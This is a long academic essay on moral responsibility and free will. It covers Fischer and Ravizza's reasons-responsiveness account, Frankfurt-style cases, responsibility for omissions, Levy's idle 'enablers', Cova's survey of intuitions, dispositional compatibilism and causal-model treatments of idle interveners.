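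Someone with guidance control must be able to recognise some moral considerations as reasons, but the reason that shows their reactivity can be non-moral, such as money. The requirement to recognise moral reasons excludes an intelligent animal that adjusts its behaviour to rewards and threats but cannot see another creature's suffering as a reason to stop. A selfish person who understands such reasons and ignores them can still be responsible. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a moderately responsive mechanism that is their own.

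### The man who would leave only in a fire

Alfred Mele objects that weak reactivity is too weak. He describes Fred, an agoraphobic man whose fear has kept him in his house for ten years, though he would leave if it were on fire. Since one possible reaction is enough, Fischer accepts that Fred counts as morally responsible on the theory as it stands. But if Fred misses a friend's funeral, it seems harsh to treat him as though he had simply preferred to stay in.

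Fischer's first response, developed in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), is that responsibility does not imply blameworthiness. Guidance control is the threshold for being eligible for attitudes such as resentment, but whether any of these attitudes is justified depends on other things, such as how hard it was to resist a desire. He gives the example of a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse, under considerable coercion that falls short of compulsion. Fischer finds it plausible that she is responsible and has acted wrongly but is not blameworthy, though he admits the example is contentious. Similarly, one could say that Fred is responsible for missing the funeral but not to blame for it.

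This makes the verdict on Fred easier to accept but less informative. We wanted an account of control partly to explain why compulsion excuses people. If Fred has the control that responsibility requires, something else has to explain why we should not blame him.

Fischer is also willing to strengthen the reactivity condition, as Mele recommends. He suggests "spheres of responsiveness", in which the outer spheres contain reactions to extreme reasons, such as a fire. A mechanism that responded only to reasons of that kind might not be responsive enough. He doesn't say where the borders would lie, but he thinks this change is compatible with his view that reactivity is all of a piece, because someone who is able to react to a reason may still find it extremely difficult to do so.

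That seems right about ability, but it means a single possible reaction no longer guarantees enough control. Difficulty also comes in degrees, and a threshold may not be the best way to handle it. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to explain why we hold some people more responsible than others. On such an account, Fred could have some responsibility for staying at home, but much less than a neighbour who couldn't be bothered to go out.

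### When is it the same mechanism?

Another possible reply to Mele is that a fire might give Fred a burst of energy or fear so great that a different mechanism would take over. If so, his leaving a burning house would not be evidence about the mechanism that normally keeps him indoors.

Fischer and Ravizza make this move about Brown, a man addicted to a highly pleasurable drug called Plezu. Brown would resist the drug only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. They conclude that he would then be acting from a different kind of mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna objects that they have no basis for this conclusion. We could just as well say that Brown has one mechanism throughout, which reacts only to strong reasons.

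Fischer and Ravizza need to avoid McKenna's description because it conflicts with their claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". If Brown's mechanism can react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones, then one reaction does not show that a mechanism can react to every reason it recognises. But if they treat Fred the same way as Brown, then Fred is not responsible, contrary to what Fischer says. The verdict on Fred depends on whether we count him as using the same mechanism when he is frightened at home and when he is frightened and running from a fire, and the theory includes no way to decide this.

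This problem arises for any mechanism. If we describe a mechanism in enough detail to include everything going on in the person's brain, the same mechanism could hardly operate when the person was considering different reasons. If we describe it as broadly as "human decision-making", nearly everyone's mechanism will be responsive, including the hand-washer's, since he presumably makes sensible decisions about other things. Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and intuition to find a description between these extremes. This is good enough for Frankfurt-style cases, because deliberating and having a computer control one's brain are obviously different kinds of process. It is much less helpful with addiction and phobias, where a single process may respond well to some reasons and badly to others.

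Ishtiyaque Haji, who also bases responsibility on guidance control, says more about what to hold fixed. His test holds fixed the desire that led to the action and the person's scheme of values. A desire counts as the same in different situations if it has the same motivational base, meaning the elements that add to or subtract from its strength. An addict's desire for a drug has such a strong base that only a few reasons, such as the fear of immediate death, can overcome it. So we can say that Brown has the same mechanism throughout, and that it is not responsive enough for him to be acting freely.

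The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could accept Haji's account as a friendly amendment. Haji's account gives the result they want about addicts and would probably give the result Mele wants about Fred. But it depends on how wide a range of reasons the mechanism responds to, so they would have to give up the idea that one reaction is enough.

Carl Ginet proposes dropping mechanisms and asking instead whether the *person as they actually were* would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. The person keeps all the dispositions they actually had, and we ignore those they would have had if the intervener had stepped in. Fischer finds this attractive but doubts that it avoids the problem. We would still need to know which changes leave the person as they actually were, for example whether Fred is still the person he actually was once he smells smoke.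 This may be no easier than deciding when two mechanisms are the same.

### Ignoring the reason that mattered

McKenna and Paul Russell raise a different objection, which applies to ordinary wrongdoers as well as to addicts. Matilda keeps dancing after hearing about her mother's accident, and we blame her for ignoring her mother. But the evidence that she could react to reasons is that she would have stopped for $1,000, which nobody offered her. If determinism is true, she would ignore her mother every time in exactly the same circumstances. It is odd that she qualifies for blame because she can react to some reason other than the one we blame her for ignoring.

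The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this is ironic but leaves open whether it is a reason to reject the view. Pereboom turns it into a complaint a wrongdoer might make, that the mechanism they acted on did not respond, and could not have responded, to their actual reason to do otherwise.

In his reply to Pereboom, Fischer grants that if determinism is true, the wrongdoer could not have acted on that reason. But he claims that the *mechanism* had a general power to respond differently to that same reason. Similarly, a good enough archer has the general power to hit a certain target, even if the wind and her grip on one occasion make it inevitable that she will miss. Fischer thinks that a responsible person's action must actually come from a mechanism with such a power. He contrasts this with R. Jay Wallace's view, which requires only that people have a general capacity to respond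 to reasons while they act.

Pereboom suggests a simpler answer to the wrongdoer, that the mechanism did respond to a reason, namely the incentive to do what they did. Fischer rejects this because the wrongdoer's complaint is about the reason they ignored.

Fischer's own answer depends on whether Matilda's mechanism could have responded to her mother's accident. If reactivity is all of a piece, meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, then her willingness to stop for $1,000 shows that it could have responded to the accident too. Many critics reject this inference, and it looks especially weak in Fred's case. According to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer has since argued that the fundamentals of the theory would survive without it.

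A more direct test would be to keep the news about Matilda's mother the same and change other things about the evening. Perhaps she would have gone if the band had been playing something dull, or if a friend had taken her by the arm. If so, that is good evidence that her mechanism can react to this reason, whether or not it would react to an offer of money. If she would have stayed however the evening had gone, her case begins to look like Fred's.

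### Reasons the person cannot see

Todd and Tognazzini find a similar gap in the treatment of receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes refrains for that reason. But, inexplicably, he cannot see *your* pain as a reason not to slap you. He does not recognise this reason in any possible situation where the same kind of mechanism operates.

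Tony still seems to meet the conditions for moderate responsiveness. He recognises a wide range of reasons, some of them moral, and he would act on one in at least one situation. Yet Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

Fischer and Ravizza might answer that Tony's blind spot is so bizarre that his recognition of reasons doesn't form an understandable pattern. But then he also wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica, even though he knows her pain is a reason not to. Todd and Tognazzini find this just as implausible.

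They consider three ways to repair the theory. One is that receptivity, too, is all of a piece, so that anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise any of them. Nobody could then have a local blind spot, which is hard to believe. A more modest proposal is that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. They find this appealing. If a friend sees why he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but claims not to see why he shouldn't have broken one to Jill, we would suspect he was being obstinate. But the proposal doesn't solve the problem, because we can imagine that Tony is blind to all reasons to do with pain, and that his only reason not to slap you is that it would hurt.

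Their preferred repair adds the condition that there is a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the person recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you but may meet it when he slaps Jessica. They credit Fischer as the first to see a version of the problem.

The new condition gives a plausible verdict about Tony, whose blind spot is described as inexplicable. Its verdict is harder to accept when the blindness is part of a vicious character. Suppose a man raised to despise foreigners really cannot see their pain as a reason for anything. The new condition excuses him from responsibility for hurting them, even if he acts out of contempt. Todd and Tognazzini stipulate that Tony is not acting on a morally reprehensible reason, because they know that some philosophers would hold him responsible if he were. Those philosophers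 will want to limit the new condition to people like Tony.

### Consequences

People are responsible for the consequences of their actions as well as for the actions themselves, so Fischer and Ravizza divide the path to an outcome into two stages. The first runs from the person's reasoning to their bodily movement, and the second from that movement to an event in the outside world. A person has guidance control of an outcome if the mechanism behind the movement is their own and moderately responsive to reasons, and if the outcome is suitably sensitive to how they move. At both stages, the test leaves out interventions that did not take place.

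In one of their cases, which Whiteley describes, Elizabeth launches a missile at Washington for her own evil reasons. If she had not, a device in her brain would have made her. She could not have prevented the bombing, but she guided it. Her own reasoning led to the launch, and without the device, a different decision would have meant no bombing.

Ginet, who accepts PAP, disagrees about cases like this. He considers an assassin, Sam, who shoots a mayor when something else would have killed the mayor at about the same time anyway. Ginet thinks Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor died then, which he could not have avoided, but is responsible for the fact that the mayor died *as a result of his action*, which he could have avoided. Ginet thinks this makes Sam as reprehensible as if nothing else would have killed the mayor.

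This resembles van Inwagen's view that Jones is not responsible for the general fact that he votes for Reagan. Fischer finds it odd that someone could be responsible for something happening in a particular way but not for it happening at all. He accepts that people are not responsible for everything that follows from what they are responsible for. But anyone who understands that the mayor died because of Sam's action thereby understands that the mayor died, and Fischer thinks responsibility should carry over in such cases, though he doesn't try to define this kind of entailment precisely. He adds that he and Ginet may agree on how much blame Sam deserves.

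### Sharks

Omissions are harder cases. In Sharks, Fischer and Ravizza's second story about John, he walks past a drowning child he thinks he could easily save. The child is not yet beyond help, but sharks he doesn't know about would have eaten John if he had jumped in. Here too, he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child.

The same goes for omitting to do something bad. Whiteley describes a case in which Bonnie decides not to rob a driver who has a flat tyre. She doesn't know that a gang protecting the driver would have attacked her if she had tried. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, she might be responsible for deciding not to rob the driver, but not for the fact that she didn't.

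At first, Fischer and Ravizza concluded from such cases that responsibility for an omission requires the ability to do what one omitted, although responsibility for an action does not require the ability to do otherwise. A variation David Kaplan suggested casts doubt on this. In Penned-In Sharks, the sharks are in a pen, and a man who wants the child to drown will release them if John jumps in. John is no more able to save the child than before, but Fischer and Ravizza now hold him responsible for not saving it, because their test leaves out interventions like the man's. On their later account, John's responsibility depends on whether the outcome was sensitive to what he did, and in the original case it was not, because of the sharks.

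Ginet sees no difference in John's control between the two cases. In reply, Fischer compares them with a third, in which an intervener would have stopped John from even deciding to help, by giving him an irresistible urge to stay on the beach. Fischer says that if we accept Frankfurt's argument about actions, we should also hold John responsible for not saving the child in this third case, since the urge never occurred. It would then be arbitrary to ignore an intervention in John's brain but not one in the water.

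Philip Swenson reasons in the opposite direction in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*:

1. In Sharks, John is not responsible for failing to save the child.
2. If he is not responsible in Sharks, he is not responsible in Penned-In Sharks.
3. If he is not responsible in Penned-In Sharks, he is not responsible when the intervener would have controlled his decision.

It follows that he is not responsible in the third case. Swenson sees no principled difference between this omission and the actions in ordinary Frankfurt-style cases, so he concludes that those cases do not refute PAP either.

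Fischer and Ravizza have to reject the second step, which means explaining why the free sharks count and the penned ones don't. They say releasing the sharks would be a "triggering event" of the sort we should ignore. Ginet argues that they cannot apply this notion consistently. One reason for worry is that the free sharks' attack never happened either, since they would not have attacked anyone until John jumped in. The free sharks were arguably part of the actual circumstances because they were already in the water, but the pen and the man watching it were actually there too. As with Fred and the fire, we have to decide which features of the situation to hold fixed.

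Defenders of Frankfurt could instead accept the second step and resist Swenson's move from omissions to actions. Cova (2017) objects that Swenson overlooks two basic conditions for responsibility, one concerning performance and the other explanation. He also cites studies in which most people judged the agent in a Frankfurt-style case responsible. Swenson thinks such judgements are misguided, so they don't show that he is wrong, but he does need to explain why most people make them.

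*Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* argues that the puzzle can't be solved by a causal difference between actions and omissions, such as that Elizabeth's launch caused the bombing but John's walking on did not cause the child's death. Fischer and Ravizza would have trouble relying on such a difference anyway, because they think John *is* responsible for the child's not being saved when the sharks are in a pen.

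## Does an idle intervener change what a person is able to do?

Fischer and Ravizza leave the intervener out of their test because someone who does nothing seems not to change the person. Frankfurt relies on the same thought when he says that Jones is as responsible with Black in the background as he would have been without him. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that we can't assume this, because an intervener who merely stands by can change what a person is capable of, and perhaps also what they are responsible for.

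### Levy's enablers

Levy, in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, describes "Frankfurt enablers", interveners who stand ready to help someone perform an action rather than, as in the usual examples, to stop them from doing something else. Cova (2014), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*, discusses one such case at length. Jillian is walking on a beach when she sees a child drowning. She is a good swimmer, but she has a pathological fear of deep water. On her own, she would panic and fail to reach the child, but she underestimates the phobia and thinks she could manage the rescue. Unknown to her, a kind neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she decided to save the child, he would dampen her fear and she would succeed. She decides not to, and the child drowns.

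Without the surgeon, Jillian would deserve blame for not trying, but she could not have saved the child and does not seem responsible for its death. With the surgeon standing by, she could have saved it. Levy argues from this difference as follows:

1. Jillian is responsible for the child's death if the surgeon is standing by, and not if he isn't.
2. The surgeon does nothing, so his presence alone must have given her a capacity that her responsibility depends on.
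3. If an idle intervener can give someone a capacity of this kind, an idle intervener may also be able to take one away.
4. So we cannot assume that Jones, with Black standing by, still has the capacities that would have made him responsible without Black.

Levy needs to show only that we can't infer that Jones is responsible from the fact that he would have been responsible without Black. He does not need to show that Jones is not responsible. He suspects we make the inference because we tacitly believe that a person's mind and its capacities lie wholly inside the skull, where an idle Black has changed nothing.

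Levy is concerned with the capacity to evaluate reasons and respond to them, so his argument threatens Fischer and Ravizza as well as Frankfurt. If that capacity depends partly on who is standing by, a test that leaves out the bystander could give the wrong answer. Levy sees no principled reason to ignore disablers like Black while counting enablers like the surgeon.

Fischer and Ravizza could be consistent by ignoring both interveners. Their test for consequences leaves out interventions that did not take place, and without the surgeon's help Jillian would have panicked. Applied strictly, the test seems to imply that she is to blame for not trying but is not responsible for the child's death. This blocks the first step of Levy's argument, but it is an uncomfortable conclusion about someone who would have saved the child if she had tried.

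### What does Jillian gain?

Other critics object to later steps in the argument. Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna deny that Jillian gains a capacity, because they think an intervener has to act before anyone gains or loses one. Levy replies that capacities can depend on features of the environment that are currently inactive. Randolph Clarke accepts that Jillian gains something but denies that the conclusion extends from omissions, such as hers, to actions such as voting.

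Cova combines these replies. He points out that two people with equal capacities can differ in responsibility because of what they did or failed to do. Jillian omits to *try* to save the child whether or not the surgeon is present. If he is present, she also omits to *save* the child, because trying would have worked. His presence therefore changes what she omits to do, which can explain her responsibility without supposing that he gave her a new capacity. An action like voting for Reagan usually stays the same action whoever is standing by, which would also explain why all of Levy's examples are about omissions.

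There may be exceptions in which an idle intervener does change the nature of an act. Cova imagines that Jones shoots a man who is trying to kill him. Jones does not know that an intervener would have stopped the attacker if Jones had said a certain word. If killing in self-defence means killing when there was no gentler way to survive, the intervener's presence means that Jones did not kill in self-defence. Cova can allow this, because he needs only some Frankfurt-style cases in which the intervener does not change the nature of the act.

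Even if Jillian gains a capacity, it may not be one that matters to Jones. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, imagine that there is no surgeon and that Jillian, after leaving the child to drown, walks on and robs an old lady. Her fear of water does not excuse the robbery. She must therefore already have had whatever capacities every responsible action requires, including the capacity to respond to reasons, so the surgeon in the original case could not have given her those. At most he gave her a capacity that matters in this situation, the capacity to rescue this child.

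Levy might answer that people can be responsive to reasons in one part of life and not in another. Mele's agoraphobic man, Fred, may reason well about everything except going out. Similarly, the robbery shows that Jillian responds to reasons on land, but perhaps she could not respond to them in deep water without the surgeon's help. Cova would say that she still has the capacity in the water but her phobia temporarily prevents her from using it. That may be right, but it assumes a view of what it is to have a capacity, which is the subject of Levy's argument.

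Cova and Naar also think that Levy compares the wrong cases. He asks whether Jillian is responsible for *failing* to save the child, but he asks whether someone in a Frankfurt-style case is responsible for *doing* what they did. A closer match for Jillian would be a woman without a phobia who decides not to save the child, when an intervener would have prevented her from deciding to save it. Cova and Naar judge that this woman is not responsible for failing to save the child, although she would have been without the intervener. On this view, an idle intervener can either create or remove responsibility for an omission.

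Fischer cannot accept this reply as it stands. The woman's situation is almost the same as John's in the version of Sharks where an intervener would have stopped him from deciding to help, and Fischer holds that John *is* responsible for not saving the child. Fischer must answer Levy some other way or give up that judgement.

### Judging the case directly

In his main reply, Cova concedes, for the sake of argument, that Levy is right about the comparison between Jones with Black and Jones without him. Frankfurt used that comparison in his argument, but Cova thinks we don't need it. In what he calls the direct argument, we consider the Frankfurt-style case by itself, judge that the person is responsible, note that they could not have done otherwise, and conclude that PAP is false.

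A defender of PAP may object that this only sets one intuition against another, because PAP is intuitive too. Cova answers that philosophers have meant so many different things by PAP that no single version can be called obvious. He also suggests that PAP seems intuitive because people easily confuse it with Frankfurt's replacement principle, which excuses people who act *only* because they have no alternative.

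The direct argument depends on people judging the person responsible without first comparing the case with an ordinary one. Cova tested this with a story from a 2011 study by Miller and Feltz. Mr Green wants a security guard, Mr Jones, to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight. He has had a device put in Jones's brain that, at exactly midnight, sends out impulses that would make Jones decide to steal the car. At that moment Jones decides to steal it on his own, so the impulses have no effect. Miller and Feltz's participants tended to hold Jones responsible, and it made no difference whether they thought he could have done otherwise.

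Cova gave the story to 200 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. He kept only the answers of the 179 who said both that Jones could not have avoided stealing the car and that Jones could not have done anything else at that moment. Of these, 163 (91 per cent) said that Jones was morally responsible.

He then asked whether they had mentally compared the story with one in which Mr Green was absent. Their answers were as follows:

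| | Jones responsible | Jones not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Made the comparison | 77 | 5 |
| Did not make it | 86 | 11 |

Ninety-four per cent of the participants who made the comparison held Jones responsible, as did 89 per cent of those who did not make it. The difference was not statistically significant. Cova also asked people to explain their answers and had two coders sort the explanations of those who held Jones responsible. Both coders found a reference to Jones's choice or decision in 133 of the 163 explanations, and to his acting on his own in 110. Neither coder found more than two people who argued that Jones would have done the same without Mr Green. Eighty-seven per cent of participants said the question was easy.

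This is good evidence that people do not need Frankfurt's comparison to reach his verdict, but weaker evidence that they reject PAP, because both of Cova's screening questions were about stealing the car and neither was about deciding to steal it. Someone could accept that Jones was bound to steal the car but still blame him because they think he could have held out until the device made the decision for him. Defenders of PAP who rely on flickers of freedom would say the same. Asking whether Jones could have *decided* otherwise, and whether he could have avoided deciding on his own, would help to distinguish people who hold this view from people who reject PAP.

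The study also sampled only Americans on one website and used a single story about a theft. People might answer differently about a rescue, or about a story that made the intervener's power more vivid.

Surveys are relevant here because philosophers on both sides appeal to what "we" would say, though no survey could settle whether Jones is responsible, since most people could be wrong about this. Nine out of ten people who accept that Jones could not have avoided the theft still hold him responsible for it, which would be surprising if PAP were as firmly part of common sense as its defenders often suggest. The explanations are perhaps more useful than the percentages. People mostly mention that Jones chose to steal the car and acted on his own, which are roughly the facts Frankfurt thinks matter.

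Those explanations cannot answer Levy, however. He replied to Cova that intuitions have sources, and that direct judgements about Jones may depend on the same mistaken view of the mind as Frankfurt's comparison. People who think Jones acted "on his own" may be assuming that an idle device cannot affect his capacities. But we also rely on intuition when we judge Jillian responsible for the child's death. As Cova points out, if our judgements about idle interveners are unreliable, Levy cannot use this one as evidence.

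### Fragile things in safe places

Cova and Naar try to show that, whatever one thinks about the boundaries of the mind, it is reasonable to treat some capacities as sensitive to an intervener and others as not. They start by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she has a ball and racquet and nothing stands in her way. An intervener can easily take away a specific ability by removing the opportunity to use it. General abilities are much harder to take away, and Cova and Naar think the capacity to respond to reasons is one of them.

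The same distinction applies to things without minds. If you wrap a fragile glass in enough packing material, it won't break when you drop it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing *masks* the glass's fragility. In a looser sense, which concerns only what would happen if you dropped it, the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break. Cova and Naar argue that interveners always affect dispositions in the looser sense but typically leave the underlying ones alone. Because this is true of both glasses and people, they conclude that our judgements about Jones need not come from a prejudice about the mind.

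Cova and Naar allow an exception for interveners who stay for a long time. Mary cannot swim. If her fairy godmother gave her a potion that would let her swim for one hour, and she never drank it, we would hardly say that she had been able to swim that day. But if she wore a magic necklace all her life that would make her swim well whenever she decided to, Cova and Naar think we would be more inclined to say that she can swim, even if she hates water and never goes in. They accept that a lifelong intervener might likewise take away a general capacity, but think this does not affect the usual cases, in which the intervener, Black, is present for a single decision.

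The exception may not work in both directions. A glass that is always kept in packing material still seems fragile. Perhaps Mary's necklace gives her an ability because she wears it and can count on it. If so, we would need to know more about a Black who is present throughout a person's life before saying what abilities he takes away.

### Could Jones have done otherwise after all?

Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith use the comparison with dispositions to defend PAP. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, calls them "dispositional compatibilists" and sees them as reviving the traditional compatibilist defence of the ability to do otherwise. They hold that abilities are dispositions or behave much like them. Jones could therefore have decided to vote for Carter even though Black would have stopped him from exercising that ability, just as the packed glass is still fragile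 even though the packing would stop it from breaking.

The dispositional compatibilists accept that Jones is responsible but deny that he has lost the ability to do otherwise. Levy, by contrast, grants that Jones may have lost that ability but doubts that we can call him responsible.

When an intervener actually steps in, the victim's masked ability does little to make them responsible. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, notes that people ordinarily cite masks to explain why someone is *not* responsible, and applies this point to people whom neuroscientists have manipulated. Dispositional compatibilists can agree that if Black had manipulated Jones, the manipulation would have excused Jones. But Black did nothing, so Jones left his ability to vote for Carter unused only because he preferred Reagan.

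In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, an early defence of the view, Vihvelin does not appeal to masks but distinguishes interveners by what triggers them. A *conditional* intervener acts when the person begins to do, or begins to decide to do, the wrong thing. However quickly this intervener reacts, the person is still able to begin. A *counterfactual* intervener, in Vihvelin's narrower sense of the term, acts on an earlier sign, such as a blush, before the person has begun to decide anything. Vihvelin thinks that this second intervener's power, while unused, removes none of the person's alternatives, although nearly everyone assumes that it removes them all. Her example is the government's power to throw her in jail, which leaves her free to do as she likes as long as the government hasn't used it.

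Vihvelin argues for this with a story about a bet. Every evening you and she toss a fair coin, and she always bets on heads. Each morning her friend Black predicts how the coin would land if he left it alone. If he foresees tails, he tampers with the coin so that it has to land heads, and if he foresees heads, he does nothing. Either way, he is finished by noon. This morning he foresaw heads and did nothing, and this evening the coin lands heads. Vihvelin says she won fairly, because the coin still had an even chance of landing tails. You would be foolish to go on playing, since the coin *will* never land tails with Black around, but it doesn't follow that it never *can*.

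One might object that if the coin had been about to land tails, Black would have tampered with it, and it would have landed heads. Vihvelin thinks this is like arguing that it would be safe for her to jump off a bridge because she wouldn't have jumped without first putting on a parachute. Whether the jump is safe depends on what would happen if she jumped as she is now, without a parachute, not on what would have led up to the jump.

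The story is convincing partly because Black has gone home before the toss, whereas the device in Pereboom's Tax Evasion is still monitoring Joe while he decides. The device fits neither of Vihvelin's descriptions very well, because its trigger, a strong moral reason, is not a sign that Joe will decide to be honest, nor is it necessarily the beginning of an honest decision. A better comparison would be a magnet under the table that switches on if the coin makes a tilt that is required for landing tails. If the magnet stays off and the coin lands heads, it is much less obvious that the coin could have landed tails on that toss.

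### Ability without opportunity

Even if Jones keeps an ability to vote for Carter, it may not be the ability PAP requires. Whittle and Christopher Franklin object to Fara's work and Vihvelin's earlier work on the grounds that responsibility seems to require an opportunity as well as an ability.

In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Cohen develops the point using Vihvelin's later distinction between narrow and wide abilities. A person has the narrow ability to do something if they have the necessary skills and capacities. They have the wide ability if they also have the means and the opportunity, and nothing outside them stands in the way. The painter Joan Mitchell, on a plane without paint or canvas, would have had only the narrow ability to paint.

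Cohen imagines that a deranged fan threatens to kill a bystander unless the swimmer Michael Phelps immediately swims 200 metres butterfly. If Phelps is in an Olympic pool, he can be responsible for not doing it. If he is walking in a dry part of the Grand Canyon, he cannot be responsible, although he is just as good a swimmer there. If responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, the best explanation of this difference is that it requires the wide ability. A dispositional compatibilist must then show that Jones keeps the wide ability to decide to vote for Carter, which is much harder than showing that he keeps the narrow one.

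Cohen argues that a person does not keep the ability to do otherwise when an intervener would have stopped them, even if the intervener stays idle. In his main example, Julie stands on a cliff and sees an injured camper across a gap too wide to jump. Black is hundreds of miles away, but he has put a device in her brain and will make a bridge appear if it detects a sign that she is about to decide to step forward. Julie knows all this, but she walks away because helping would make her late for a concert. It seems that she could have helped the camper, and the reason must be that Black would have responded to the sign. If we imagine the sign occurring while Black stays idle, there is no bridge for her to cross.

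We should then treat Jones the same way. If the sign of a decision for Carter had occurred, Black would have responded and made Jones decide to vote for Reagan. We could say that Jones had the wide ability to decide otherwise only by imagining the sign occurring while Black stays idle, which we must not do with Julie. Idle interveners can take away abilities as well as add them. If the bridge were already there and Black would remove it on detecting the sign, Julie could not help the camper.

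Julie knows about Black and Jones doesn't, but Cohen replies that this doesn't affect what Black would do on detecting the sign. One could also say that Julie cannot yet help the camper and can only make herself able to help by deciding to step forward. This natural description resembles what Cova says about people who carry a potion they haven't drunk. But Cohen points out that Vihvelin can't use it, because Julie seems responsible for not helping, and if she is responsible but was unable to help, PAP is false.

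Although Cohen and Levy both use enablers, they reach different conclusions. Cohen argues only that Jones lacks the ability that PAP requires, and leaves open whether Jones is responsible anyway. He directs his argument at compatibilists who accept PAP and assumes that determinism doesn't by itself take away wide abilities. Incompatibilists can still appeal to the prior-sign dilemma.

Fischer can accept most of this. Jones lacks the wide ability to do otherwise, so he has no regulative control over his decision. He keeps the narrow ability, much as the wrapped glass keeps its fragility, and this fits Fischer's claim that the mechanism behind a responsible action has a general power to respond to reasons. But the narrow ability is not enough for guidance control, since someone may have it even while a drug or a manipulator causes their action.

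### Actual causes instead of abilities

Carolina Sartorio avoids the dispute about abilities by basing responsibility on the actual causes of what a person does. Those causes can include absences. A plant may die because nobody watered it, and a person may do something partly because there is no sufficient reason to do otherwise. On her account, being sensitive to reasons means acting because of such absences as well as the reasons one has.

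Zappa goes on playing the banjo partly because nobody has given him a good reason to stop. If the water is clean, the hand-washer has no good reason to stop either, but this has nothing to do with why he goes on washing, since he would also wash in contaminated water. We can therefore distinguish them by what actually moves them, without first asking what either is able to do or which mechanism to hold fixed.

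This gives Sartorio an answer to Levy. Even if Garcia's readiness to keep Zappa at the banjo changes some of Zappa's abilities, Zappa's responsibility depends on why he actually plays, and Garcia has no part in that. The account also makes it unnecessary to decide whether Zappa's ability to stop is masked or gone.

But it is harder to say which absences are causes. The most obvious test is whether Zappa would have stopped if given a good reason. He would not have, because Garcia was ready to intervene, so by this test the lack of a reason made no difference to his playing. We used the same kind of test to show that the clean water doesn't explain the hand-washing, so we cannot simply drop it for Zappa. One could ask instead what Zappa would have done if Garcia had been away, but then we must again ask whether we may leave out the intervener. Sartorio needs an account of causation in which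 an absence can help cause an action even when a backup would have produced the same action.

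## How do causal models and games represent an idle intervener?

Sartorio's difficulty with absences is a version of an older problem about causes, which arises whenever a backup would have produced the same outcome. Computer scientists and philosophers have written formal definitions of causation to deal with backups, and some have applied these definitions to Frankfurt-style cases. Others define responsibility by the strategies people have in a game. The two approaches often lead to different conclusions about who is responsible when an intervener stays idle.

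### Holding the intervener still

A causal model is a set of variables, with equations that define how some of them depend on others. To work out what would have happened if something had been different, we set one variable to a new value, ignoring its usual equation, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

A model of Sally's turn in the dual-control car needs only three variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. H is whether she decides to steer right. M is whether the instructor intervenes, which he does exactly when she doesn't decide to steer right, so M = not-H. O is whether the car goes right, which it does if either of them steers it that way, so O = H or M.

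| | H | M | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change H and let M respond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change H and hold M at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we change only Sally's decision, the instructor intervenes and the car still goes right, which is why she has no regulative control over its direction. But if we also hold fixed that the instructor did nothing, the car no longer goes right, so its direction did depend on her decision.

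Theorists of causation call this pattern early preemption, because one process produces the outcome and cuts off the backup before it gets started. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, which he wrote with Max Kleiman-Weiner, uses the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she doesn't. The equations are the same as Sally's. Their definition of a cause has roughly these conditions:

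1. The cause and the outcome both happened.
2. If we change the cause while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, the outcome does not happen.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping it and sneezing" is not a further cause.)

Suzy's throw meets the second condition because we may hold fixed that Billy didn't throw, and Sally's decision meets it in the same way. The instructor's inaction does not meet it, because the car would also have gone right if the instructor had joined in.

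Holding M at 0 has the same effect as Fischer and Ravizza's rule that we should leave out interventions that didn't take place. The same procedure explains why Suzy broke the bottle, where nobody's freedom is in question, and this helps their case. The procedure would also help Sartorio, because the lack of a good reason to stop can count as a cause of Zappa's playing once we hold Garcia idle.

### Jones, Black and the poison

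Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, applies causal models to a Frankfurt-style case directly. Jones poisons Smith, who dies. If Jones had not done so, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The equations are:

- Smith dies = Jones poisons him or Jones shoots him
- Jones shoots him = Black manipulates Jones
- Black manipulates Jones = Jones does not poison Smith

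This is Sally's model with an extra step between the intervention and the outcome. Beckers compares three definitions of causation, including the one Halpern uses, and the poisoning is a cause of the death under all three. He thinks the causal structure is "entirely unproblematic" and is surprised that philosophers writing about these cases have almost never used causal models. He says his case has the same structure as Frankfurt's, except that it concerns a consequence rather than an action.

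Beckers uses the case to criticise Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's influential formal account of responsibility. They define a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guarantees the outcome but would not do so without it. Beckers accepts much of this but objects to how they represent people's conduct. Their variables stand for strategies, such as "manipulate Jones if he doesn't use the poison", and a single equation connects the strategies to the outcome. Under this equation, Smith dies in the Frankfurt-style case if Jones poisons him or Black adopts that strategy.

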